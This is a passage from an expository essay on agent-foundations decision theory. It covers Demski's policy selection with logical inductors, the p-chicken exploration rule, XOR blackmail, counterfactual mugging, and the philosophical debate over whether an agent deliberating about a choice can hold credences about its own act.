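Demski builds a decision procedure on this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). For round *n*, he chooses a much smaller number *f*(*n*), and the agent proceeds as follows:

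1. It runs its inductor for only *f*(*n*) steps.
2. Using this early state, it estimates the expected utility of each policy on a list, conditional on adopting that policy, and picks the best. It sometimes explores by picking another, in a way the early state can't foresee.
3. It runs the inductor on to step *n*.
4. It applies the policy to the credences and observations of the later state and takes the resulting action.

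The list of policies has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, the early state would have poor estimates for most policies, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overestimated. With slow growth, traders can profit by betting against the overestimates, and their bets correct them.

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the later state, which can work out what the early state chose. So *c* is near 1 whenever the agent's policy is to one-box, even if it picked that policy by exploring. The early state learns that one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 0, so it chooses to one-box.

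The procedure can also handle a predictor that is weaker than the agent. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent computes for longer than the predictor and can work out its exact forecast. If the agent uses this forecast to choose, it treats the box's contents as settled and two-boxes, which the predictor learns to expect. If the agent instead chooses its policy from a state early enough for the predictor to reproduce, the predictor can respond to that choice. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above that. With the usual payoffs, this earns about $1,000,050 a round on average.

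A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that relies on proofs can't easily do the same. It would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's conclusions are sound. The version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches probably rules out any such moment. An inductor, however, can learn to trust a stronger predictor without checking its proofs.

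### Deciding before the letter or the box

The procedure is largely updateless, since the agent compares policies before seeing the observation. In XOR blackmail, it compares the average costs worked out earlier, which are 2*d* per round for refusing and 1 + *d* for paying. Demski concludes that an agent using policy selection eventually refuses, because the disaster is equally likely under either policy.

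The agent can learn these figures because it judges a policy by all the rounds in which it had that policy, including those without a letter. When its policy is to refuse, in most rounds it receives no letter and loses nothing. LIEDT and LICDT never count those rounds when they compare paying with refusing.

In transparent Newcomb, before the agent sees the boxes, a policy of one-boxing when the box is full is worth $1,000,000 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $1,000. The agent chooses to one-box, and the predictor foresees this and fills the box. The agent could then get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but it no longer compares the two options.

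An agent that refuses the letter for this reason responds to the stakes, unlike an agent that refuses only because p-chicken stops it. If paying were profitable, the early state would choose to pay.

### The ceiling at the level of policies

The early state still has to explore, so it needs something like p-chicken for its credences about its own policy. One participant in the discussion of *Predictable Exploration* recommends using the chicken rule again at this level, but expects versions of the same problems to return. Demski doesn't calculate how much harm the ceiling does there, but the harm is easy to calculate for the two refusal cases.

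If the agent applies p-chicken with ε = 0.01 to its choice of policy and then follows that policy without further exploration, it adopts the worse policy in 1 percent of rounds.

| | P-chicken after the observation | P-chicken on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail, average loss, *d* = 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| XOR blackmail, average loss, *d* = 0.01 | 0.515 | 0.030 |
| Transparent Newcomb, average winnings | about $1,000 | $990,010 |

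The ceiling now reduces the agent's expected payoff only by the usual amount, ε times the difference in payoff between the two policies. In transparent Newcomb, the agent loses 1 percent of the prize instead of nearly all of it, because a full box can no longer affect the credence the rule responds to. The agent may be certain that it will one-box by the time it sees the box, but this does no harm.

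In XOR blackmail with a very rare disaster, the two agents lose almost the same amount. But if the designer reduces ε to 0.0001, the loss of the agent that explores over policies falls to 0.0003, while the other agent's loss rises to about 0.50.

The improvement depends on the early state having no information that the predictor controls. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* includes a case where this is doubtful. Someone designs an agent to plant flowers, examines its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but planting is better for it than never existing. If the early state contains no information about whether the agent exists, the agent chooses to plant. But an agent might easily infer its own existence, from axioms about itself or from its senses, before it chooses a policy, and it then has no reason to plant.

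Under p-chicken, an agent that knows it exists would eventually refuse to plant, even if it wants to plant. Suppose the agent faces this problem repeatedly and knows, when it chooses, that its creator has run it. The creator runs the agent only in rounds in which it will plant, so the agent's credence that it will plant approaches 1. Once this credence exceeds the ceiling, the agent chooses not to plant, and the creator stops running it. The same refusal occurs in transparent Newcomb, where the full box plays the role that the agent's existence plays here.

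Policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. Demski gives a proof sketch, based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas, for a troll that blows up the bridge when the agent explores. A slower *f* only delays the failure, because the early state eventually becomes strong enough to find the proof that crossing is bad. Paul Christiano replied that he didn't believe the argument without looking more closely at its use of Löb's theorem, and Demski agreed that it needed checking.

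### Counterfactual mugging

In the refusal cases, an agent can in principle see how its policy affects its income round by round. Counterfactual mugging is a harder test of commitment. As *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

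An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so EDT and CDT both refuse. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 · (−$10) + 0.5 · $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An updateless agent therefore pays, even when it knows the coin has landed heads.

Garrabrant's second obstacle has the same form. The agent again chooses between the $5 and the $10, and it knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor predicts that the agent would take the $5 *if the bit were 0*. Always taking the $10 earns $10. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 earns $5 half the time and $110 the other half, for an average of $57.50.

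An agent that explores and updates on the bit always comes to prefer the $10. When the bit is 0, there is no reward, and the agent correctly learns that taking the $10 pays $5 more. When the bit is 1, its choice has no effect on what it would have done had the bit been 0. The agent loses the reward because it considers only the case it is in. A weak predictor or surprising exploration can't explain the loss, because Garrabrant's predictor can foresee exploration and predict exactly how the agent would respond to either value.

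He doesn't think the example is contrived. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, even if others think less of them for it, so that refusing doesn't reveal anything when they do have one. Poker players similarly choose how to play a weak hand partly to do better with the strong hands they might have held.

Before it learns the bit, the agent can foresee that it will take the $10 either way, and it would prefer to commit to taking the $5 if the bit is 0. Garrabrant counts this as a failure of reflective stability, meaning that the agent would rather follow a different decision theory. A standard Bayesian agent could choose a policy using its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. A logical inductor has no comparable prior, because its later credences don't come from conditioning an original set of beliefs on what it has learned.

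### How early the early state should be

Policy selection uses an early state of the inductor in place of the missing prior, and Demski doesn't claim to know which state to use. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is a digit of π. The agent learns to pay only if the digit is too hard for the early state to compute. If *f* grows more slowly, the agent also learns to pay on easier digits, but it takes longer to settle on sensible policies.

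For example, if *f*(*n*) were the base-2 logarithm of *n*, the inductor's state after 23 steps would determine the policy for round 8,388,608, even though its prices may all still be badly wrong at that point. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" that works only if the early state is already sensible but doesn't yet include the information it needs to ignore.

Several commenters looked for ways to avoid this problem. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent check for such problems at the beginning and decide at once how to respond, but Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier state to choose how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra levels protect the agent from learning too much but make the earliest level's decisions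 sillier. In his view, no general solution exists, because it would require knowing in advance exactly which information to use.

Committing early also causes trouble when several agents try it. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski considers games like Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and a driver that responds to what it learns then has to swerve. But two updateless drivers both want to commit first, before learning what the other will do. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent has less time and knowledge for choosing a policy than it would have for choosing an action, even though choosing a policy is harder.

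By then, Demski had come to doubt that an agent should ignore the results of its own calculations, though he still thought it worth being updateless about ordinary facts such as coin flips. He was uneasy about this distinction because he doubted that the two kinds of information could be cleanly separated. He raised the possibility that an agent might learn to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed early state.

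*Understanding Trust* suggests that an agent of this kind should learn to use information exactly when the predictor's forecast uses it, since that is the best updateless policy. Its example is a variation on counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the reward instead depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which flips it saw.

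Demski and colleagues derive a more general condition from this. An agent can safely respond to an observation as an updateful agent would if its response has a negligible effect on how well it does in other cases and on how likely each case is. Both refusal cases fail the second part, because a policy of paying changes the chance of a letter from *d* to 1 − *d*, and a policy of one-boxing changes the chance of a full box from 0 to 1. The condition therefore correctly identifies the letter and the full box as observations that call for a prior commitment.

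They don't yet know how to build an agent that applies this test to its own calculations. One obstacle is that an inductor has prices for only a limited number of statements at any time, and a statement listing all its later credences would be far longer than any of them. Its early state therefore can't directly evaluate policies that depend on all those credences. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to address this in unpublished work, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further conditions, it would support a suitable updateless theory.

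### Whether an agent would keep its exploration rule

An agent that could rewrite its own code might delete p-chicken. *musings on exploration* predicts that any agent with an exploration step would remove that step as it matured, because the step can lead to catastrophe and interrupts an otherwise consistent effort to maximise utility. AIXI, for example, always expects at least as much reward without an added exploration step as with one. Even in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that has learned both payoffs can see that deleting the rule would earn it another 5 cents a round.

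A reply there argues that an agent would keep the rule if the rule is useful and the agent can recognise this. The argument is strongest for the proof-based chicken rule, which has no downside for a sound agent. Without it, the agent may lose the ability to reason about actions it won't take. The reply compares the decision to transparent Newcomb, because what the agent would do if it found a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds none. An agent that judged the rule only after finding such a proof would want to drop it, but one that considered both cases in advance might keep it. According to the reply, an agent could also plausibly rely on the rule in general and decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge.

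This defence carries over less easily to p-chicken, which makes the agent actually take worse actions. The answer also depends on when the agent decides. Consider XOR blackmail with ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.0001. An agent that has opened a letter and is about to refuse because of the ceiling expects to lose 2 under the rule and 1 without it, so it would delete the rule and pay if it could. If it deleted the rule permanently, its average loss would rise from 0.01 to 1.0001 a round. An agent deciding before any letter came would replace the rule with a policy of refusing, and its average loss would fall to 0.0002.

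Demski and colleagues study when agents want to modify themselves. They prove that if an agent uses its prior to choose its whole policy at once, and its utility depends only on how it ends up behaving, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. This is because the agent can directly choose any behaviour that it could force on itself by rewriting its code.

The theorem needs stronger assumptions for an agent that chooses its response to each observation separately, even though the agent still uses its prior to choose. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is told that it is making the second press, and it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red the first time, it presses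 red again. Such an agent would benefit from committing to green beforehand, so the theorem has to assume that such problems don't arise.

These theorems apply to agents that only maximise expected utility, so they don't show that an agent would preserve a separate exploration step. An agent may also be unable to learn from experience whether to keep that step. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time. An agent that permanently deletes its exploration rule would have to rely on its current beliefs, including those about actions it has rarely tried.

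## Should a deliberating agent have credences about its own choice?

P-chicken requires the agent to have a credence in an act that it is still deciding whether to perform. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent has no such credence. Isaac Levi summarized this view by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, the refusals depend on a mistake in how Demski's agents work.

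Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while it is choosing. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis for the acts an agent is choosing between now, though Levi allows the agent to predict other people's choices and its own later ones.

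The chicken rule and the weak thesis both keep the agent from being certain about its choice. P-chicken also keeps the agent from being nearly certain, but it can do so only if the strong thesis is false.

### Betting on one's own act

Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent's credence in a statement is its betting rate, which is the ratio of price to stake at which it would take either side of a bet.
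2. The agent is certain that it will do whatever is best for it, counting any bets it has made.
3. It will therefore buy a bet on one of its own acts whenever the net gain, stake minus price, is large enough to make that act the best one. It then wins by performing the act.
4. So whether it buys depends on the difference between stake and price, not on their ratio.
5. The agent therefore has no betting rate for the act, and so no credence in it.

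Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem prefers the $10 bill, and somebody offers it a bet that costs $10 and pays $16 if it takes the $5 bill. Buying the bet and taking the $5 leaves it with $11 instead of $10, so it buys the bet. If the bet costs $5 and pays $8, the odds are the same, but buying it and taking the $5 leaves the agent with only $8, so it declines.

Rabinowicz rejects step 2. An agent that isn't sure it will follow through may decline even a bet with a large gain. An agent that is certain it will choose the best option is also certain it won't choose the others, which the weak thesis rules out.

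The argument doesn't need this certainty. If an offer makes the act more attractive, it also makes the agent more likely to perform it, so the agent's response can't reveal the credence it had before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this but concludes only that bets are a poor way to measure such credences. He describes a bet that wouldn't affect the agent's motives, because the agent commits to it with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose the agent's credence that it will perform the act is 0.7, and the bet pays $10 if it does. At a price of $7, buying and selling both break even on average. At $6, buying gains $1 on average and selling loses $1. If the agent judges the commitment by whichever side is worse, it accepts only at $7, which reveals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely so uncertain about which side they will get.

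Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find a similar obstacle in Frank Ramsey's theory, which defines credences by an agent's choices among gambles. If the agent can choose whether to accept gamble A, a further gamble on whether it accepts A adds a prize to one of its options, so its choice reveals what it wants rather than how likely it thinks it is to accept. But Liu and Price add that the theory can easily be extended by giving the agent a digital assistant that keeps probabilities for the agent's acts.

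A logical inductor is much like this assistant. Its traders bet, and the agent reads the resulting price. Spohn's argument doesn't apply directly to the traders, because they can't win a bet by deciding what the agent does. They can still influence the action by moving the price, since p-chicken responds to it.

### Levi's argument

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies to Rabinowicz and restates his own argument:

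1. If an agent is certain that it won't take an option, that option isn't available to it.
2. If an agent has credences about its options and they match its betting rates, it must be certain that it will choose one of the best options.
3. So only the best options are available.
4. Principles of rational choice then have nothing to rule out.
5. These principles should sometimes rule something out, so the agent should not have such credences.

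The argument for step 2 also uses a bet. Suppose the agent prefers the $10 and can buy a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10. If it pays $1 for the bet and takes the $10, it ends up with $10, which is better than taking the $5. So Levi concludes that it should be willing to pay any price up to $1 for the bet. Its betting rate is then 1, and it must be certain of taking the $10.

Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't make an agent willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is doubt about whether they will change lanes. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts, so it can't be in doubt about whether it will do both. If it has to evaluate the bet alone, he says, it isn't deliberating about the bill.

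An agent that follows p-chicken can be uncertain about its choice, because the rule may make it take the $5 after it has bought the bet. If its credence is 0.99, it loses a cent on average by buying the bet for $1. Step 2 therefore fails for this agent. Levi could reply that the agent doesn't fully control its choice.

Levi thinks act credences are useless for deliberation, though not contradictory. Spohn likewise says that a decision maker chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz replies that uselessness would not justify discarding a credence for which the agent still has good evidence. The credence could also help the agent decide which options deserve attention, and in some problems it affects how good the options look.

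### Having a credence and using it

James Joyce rejects the ban on credences about one's own choice in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce, 2007). He argues that an agent's beliefs about its available acts are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts. An agent can create evidence by deciding that outweighs earlier correlations, so it is free to believe what it wants about what it will do.

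However, Joyce agrees with Levi that such beliefs don't justify an act. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he calls it a fallacy to conclude that one should do something because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. He also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Under P-chicken, the credence determines what the agent does, although a high credence isn't treated as a reason why the act is bad.

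Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the ban on credences about one's own choice conflicts with the usual rules for credences. Liu and Price discuss several of his objections in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). Under the ban, an agent's credences about its options would vanish when it began to deliberate and return when it finished, although the usual rules say credences should change only in response to evidence. Someone predicting an apparent stranger's choice would lose those predictions on discovering that the choice was their own. An onlooker could have a credence about a person's choice while the person, who usually knows more, could not.

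An agent that had no credences about its own choice would also lack credences about other events tied to that choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq. His wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so if he can't have a credence that he will go there, he can't have one that she will worry either.

Liu and Price reply that such gaps in credence are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 percent sure that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch, and she has no settled credence while she walks in the garden thinking it over. They also give a deeper reason for the gaps. Someone who wonders whether they believe it is raining normally considers the weather, not their own mind. Similarly, a guest who is deciding whether to order toast answers "Will I order toast?" by deciding.

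But they concede that an agent can store its old credence or carry a device that predicts its choice. Whether this counts as the *agent's* credence depends on what one means by "agent" and "credence". A program with a logical inductor certainly stores such a number, and the program's designer has to decide whether the number may affect the action. P-chicken would stop working if the designer followed Levi and removed the number, or if the program kept the number but ignored it when choosing, as Joyce would allow.

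### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives a causal version of Jeffrey's ratification test. Let U_X(Y) be the utility the agent would expect from doing Y instead, on the assumption that it is going to do X. Then

X is ratifiable if and only if U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y) for every option Y

In XOR blackmail, whether paying is ratifiable depends on whether the agent uses the causal or evidential version of the test. If a causal agent assumes that it will pay, it infers that there is no disaster. By causal reasoning, it would then lose 1 by paying and nothing by refusing, so paying isn't ratifiable. An evidential agent treats refusing as evidence of a disaster even when it expects to pay, which is why paying passed the test earlier.

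In some problems, no option passes the causal test; the standard example is Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, and he can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will wait there. Suppose the prediction is right 90 percent of the time, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the journey lowers the total by 1.

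Let *x* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*. By causal reasoning, his options are worth

- Aleppo: 10 · (0.9 − 0.8*x*) − 1 = 8 − 8*x*
- Damascus: 10 · (0.1 + 0.8*x*) = 1 + 8*x*

| Credence *x* in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Effect on *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | Aleppo looks better |
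| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | *x* rises |
| 0.4375 | 4.5 | 4.5 | *x* stays the same |
| 0.75 | 2 | 7 | *x* falls |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | Damascus looks better |

Whether the man is sure he will stay or sure he will leave, he would do better to do the opposite, so neither option is ratifiable. His credence settles at 0.4375, where the options look equally good.

### How deliberation reaches the balance

Brian Skyrms models how an agent gets to such a point. The agent starts with a probability for each act, representing its indecision. It calculates each act's expected utility and the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities. It then shifts probability towards acts that are better than the average and repeats the process. Harper describes one rule of this kind, the Darwin dynamic:

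new P(X) = old P(X) × U(X) / average utility

If the man starts with a credence of 0.25 that he will go to Aleppo, then going there is worth 6 and going to Damascus is worth 3, and the average weighted by his credences is 3.75. His new credence is 0.25 × 6/3.75 = 0.4. The next two steps bring it to about 0.432 and 0.437. If he starts at 0.9, it drops to 0.468 and then 0.441. Each change in his credence about his own act also changes his credence about where Death will be.

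The result of deliberation can depend on the agent's starting probabilities. Under the Darwin dynamic, an act that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, because each update multiplies the current probability. Harper also describes a game in which a player can take a safe 0.6 or make a risky move worth 1 if the other player answers well. With equal starting probabilities, the risky move seems worth only 0.5, so longer deliberation makes the player more confident in the safe option. Harper argues that rational players would get 1 instead, because the other player can work out the right answer.

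*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains that Skyrms also found that deliberation doesn't always lead an evidential agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. This can happen if the agent's act provides less evidence about the box's contents as the agent becomes more certain of its choice. As an illustration, let the gap between the probabilities of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing be 3.2*y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the agent's credence in two-boxing. At *y* = 0.5, the gap is 0.8 and one-boxing looks much better, so *y* falls. It settles at about 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001 and the expected gain from one-boxing equals the extra $1,000 from two-boxing.

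Huttegger argues that EDT agrees with CDT in more cases under a different model of deliberation. The two still conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, meaning that it may not carry out what it decides. An agent that follows p-chicken always has reason to expect this.

An agent that reaches a balance can still lose money to an accurate predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each, of which a buyer may take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. A causal buyer thinks at least one box has at least a 50 percent chance of holding $3, so he values it at $0.50 or more above its price. But whichever box he buys has only a 25 percent chance of holding $3, so he loses $0.25 on average. If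 he knows the day before that he will buy a box, he would pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. Levi's ban wouldn't prevent that payment, because it allows an agent to predict its later choices.

*The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco, 2025) raises a related difficulty for versions of CDT that use credences about what *would* happen if the agent acted. Fusco argues, from assumptions that supporters and critics share, that these credences become equal to ordinary conditional probabilities once we account for what the agent would believe on learning that it had acted. If so, they can't justify choosing differently from EDT.

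### A balance of payoffs and a ceiling

In Death in Damascus, the agent is indifferent between its options at a credence of 0.4375. That figure depends on the payoffs, and falls to 0.3125 if the journey costs 3 instead of 1. At the p-chicken ceiling, the agent still prefers one option. With ε = 0.01, p-chicken caps its credence in that option at 0.99, whatever the payoffs are.

A logical inductor produces both results in a similar way. Suppose Death's prediction depends only on the inductor's credence *c* that the agent will go to Aleppo, so that Death is there with probability 0.1 + 0.8*c*. The agent knows *c* and goes to Aleppo whenever *c* is below 0.4375. This is Garrabrant's threshold program with *p* = 0.4375, so *c* converges to 0.4375. The payoffs set the threshold here, whereas the designer sets it in the other case by choosing ε. P-chicken has no long-run effect in this version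 of Death in Damascus, because 0.4375 is far from both 0.01 and 0.99.

XOR blackmail has no such balance. Given a letter, LIEDT prefers to pay whether its credence in paying is 0.01 or 0.98, so ordinary deliberation would make it certain of paying. Causal reasoning favours refusing by 1 at every credence. The agent's refusal therefore isn't the kind of indecision Skyrms studies.

### What a ban would change

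Without credences about its own acts, the agent could not follow p-chicken, so it would no longer refuse an offer because it expected to accept. This removes one of the four conditions for the refusal, but the predictor would still select what the agent sees. In XOR blackmail, the agent would pay whenever it received a letter, as it would if it had deleted p-chicken. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that knew the payoffs would still see only empty boxes.

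The ban would also cover much more than the act itself. Rabinowicz points out that if an event E is correlated with an act A, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

so a credence in E, together with the two conditional credences, fixes the credence in A. Let E be the disaster and A be paying, after a letter has come. The disaster then has probability 0 given payment and 1 given refusal, so P(A) = 1 − P(E). If the agent's credence in the disaster is 0.01, its credence in paying must be 0.99. To obey the ban, it would have to stop having any credence about whether the disaster had struck.

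Levi accepts a similar consequence for Newcomb's problem, which he says isn't a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction. But an agent could still receive such a letter and would need some way to respond.

An agent without credences about its own choice would also still need to learn about untried acts. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have credences conditional on its acts without having credences in the acts. This avoids the undefined ratio 0/0, but the agent still wouldn't know which conditional credences are accurate. Garrabrant's rich trader could still make the $10 look worthless as long as the agent never took it. The agent could explore without act credences by flipping a coin, but the result would then depend on whether the predictor could foresee how the coin lands.

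### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for fixed-point decision theory, takes the opposite approach and makes self-prediction the basis of choice. The agent has a function *f* that describes how its beliefs affect the world. If it held the belief *p*, the true probabilities would be *f*(*p*). A belief is self-fulfilling if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and the agent adopts the self-fulfilling belief with the highest expected utility.

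The applications here are not Demski's. In the five-and-ten problem, let *x* be the agent's credence that it will take the $10, and suppose that it takes the $10 with probability *x*. Every value of *x* is then self-fulfilling. Expected utility is highest at *x* = 1, so the agent becomes certain that it will take the $10 and therefore takes it.

This method can give a different answer from Skyrms's dynamics. Take the version of Death in Damascus in which Death responds only to the agent's credence, and suppose again that the agent acts with the probability it predicts. Its expected utility is

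*x*(8 − 8*x*) + (1 − *x*)(1 + 8*x*) = 1 + 15*x* − 16*x*²

Expected utility is highest at *x* = 15/32 (about 0.469), where it is about 4.516. It is 4.5 at *x* = 0.4375, where the two cities look equally good. At 0.469, Damascus looks better than Aleppo by 0.5, so an agent following Skyrms's dynamics would keep adjusting its credence. FixDT keeps the belief because no other self-fulfilling belief has a higher expected utility.

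In XOR blackmail, whether the agent pays depends on when it chooses its belief about its own response. After a letter arrives, "I will pay and there is no disaster" and "I will refuse and there is a disaster" are both consistent with an accurate predictor. The agent prefers the first belief, so it pays. If it chooses before any letter arrives, it adopts the belief that it would refuse, because that belief leads to an average loss of only 2*d*.

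FixDT doesn't by itself solve the problem of untried acts. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks the $10 bill is worthless. It adopts the belief that it will take the $5 and get $5, and every round confirms this. To discover the mistake, it would need to believe that it might take the $10, and by its own estimate that belief would cost it money. A designer could make it explore by requiring its credence in each act to stay above ε, but this would also bring back the ceiling.

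### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

The embedded version of AIXI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can learn about itself from what it does. It can also treat its actions as evidence about other agents that run similar programs.

A prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs shows how this can lead to cooperation. Suppose the agent has credence *h* that the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the other player to cooperate with some fixed probability. Compared with defecting, cooperating raises the agent's payoff by 1 if the other player is a copy and lowers it by 1 if not, so its expected advantage is *h* − (1 − *h*) = 2*h* − 1. The agent cooperates if *h* is above one half. Ordinary AIXI doesn't reason this way, because it doesn't treat its own action as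 evidence about the other player. The same use of evidence would lead an embedded agent to pay in XOR blackmail after receiving the letter.

An agent that predicts its own actions may not learn about the ones it avoids. If its prior gives every action nonzero probability, its expectations conditional on each action are defined, but they can still be wrong.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the $10 bill. Both give the same probability that the agent takes the bill in each round, but the first implies that the bill pays $10 and the second that it pays nothing. If the agent's credences in them are 0.4 and 0.6, taking the bill has an expected payoff of $4, so an agent that maximises only the current round's payoff takes the $5. Both hypotheses gave this choice the same probability, so observing it doesn't change the agent's credences, and it takes the $5 again in the next round.
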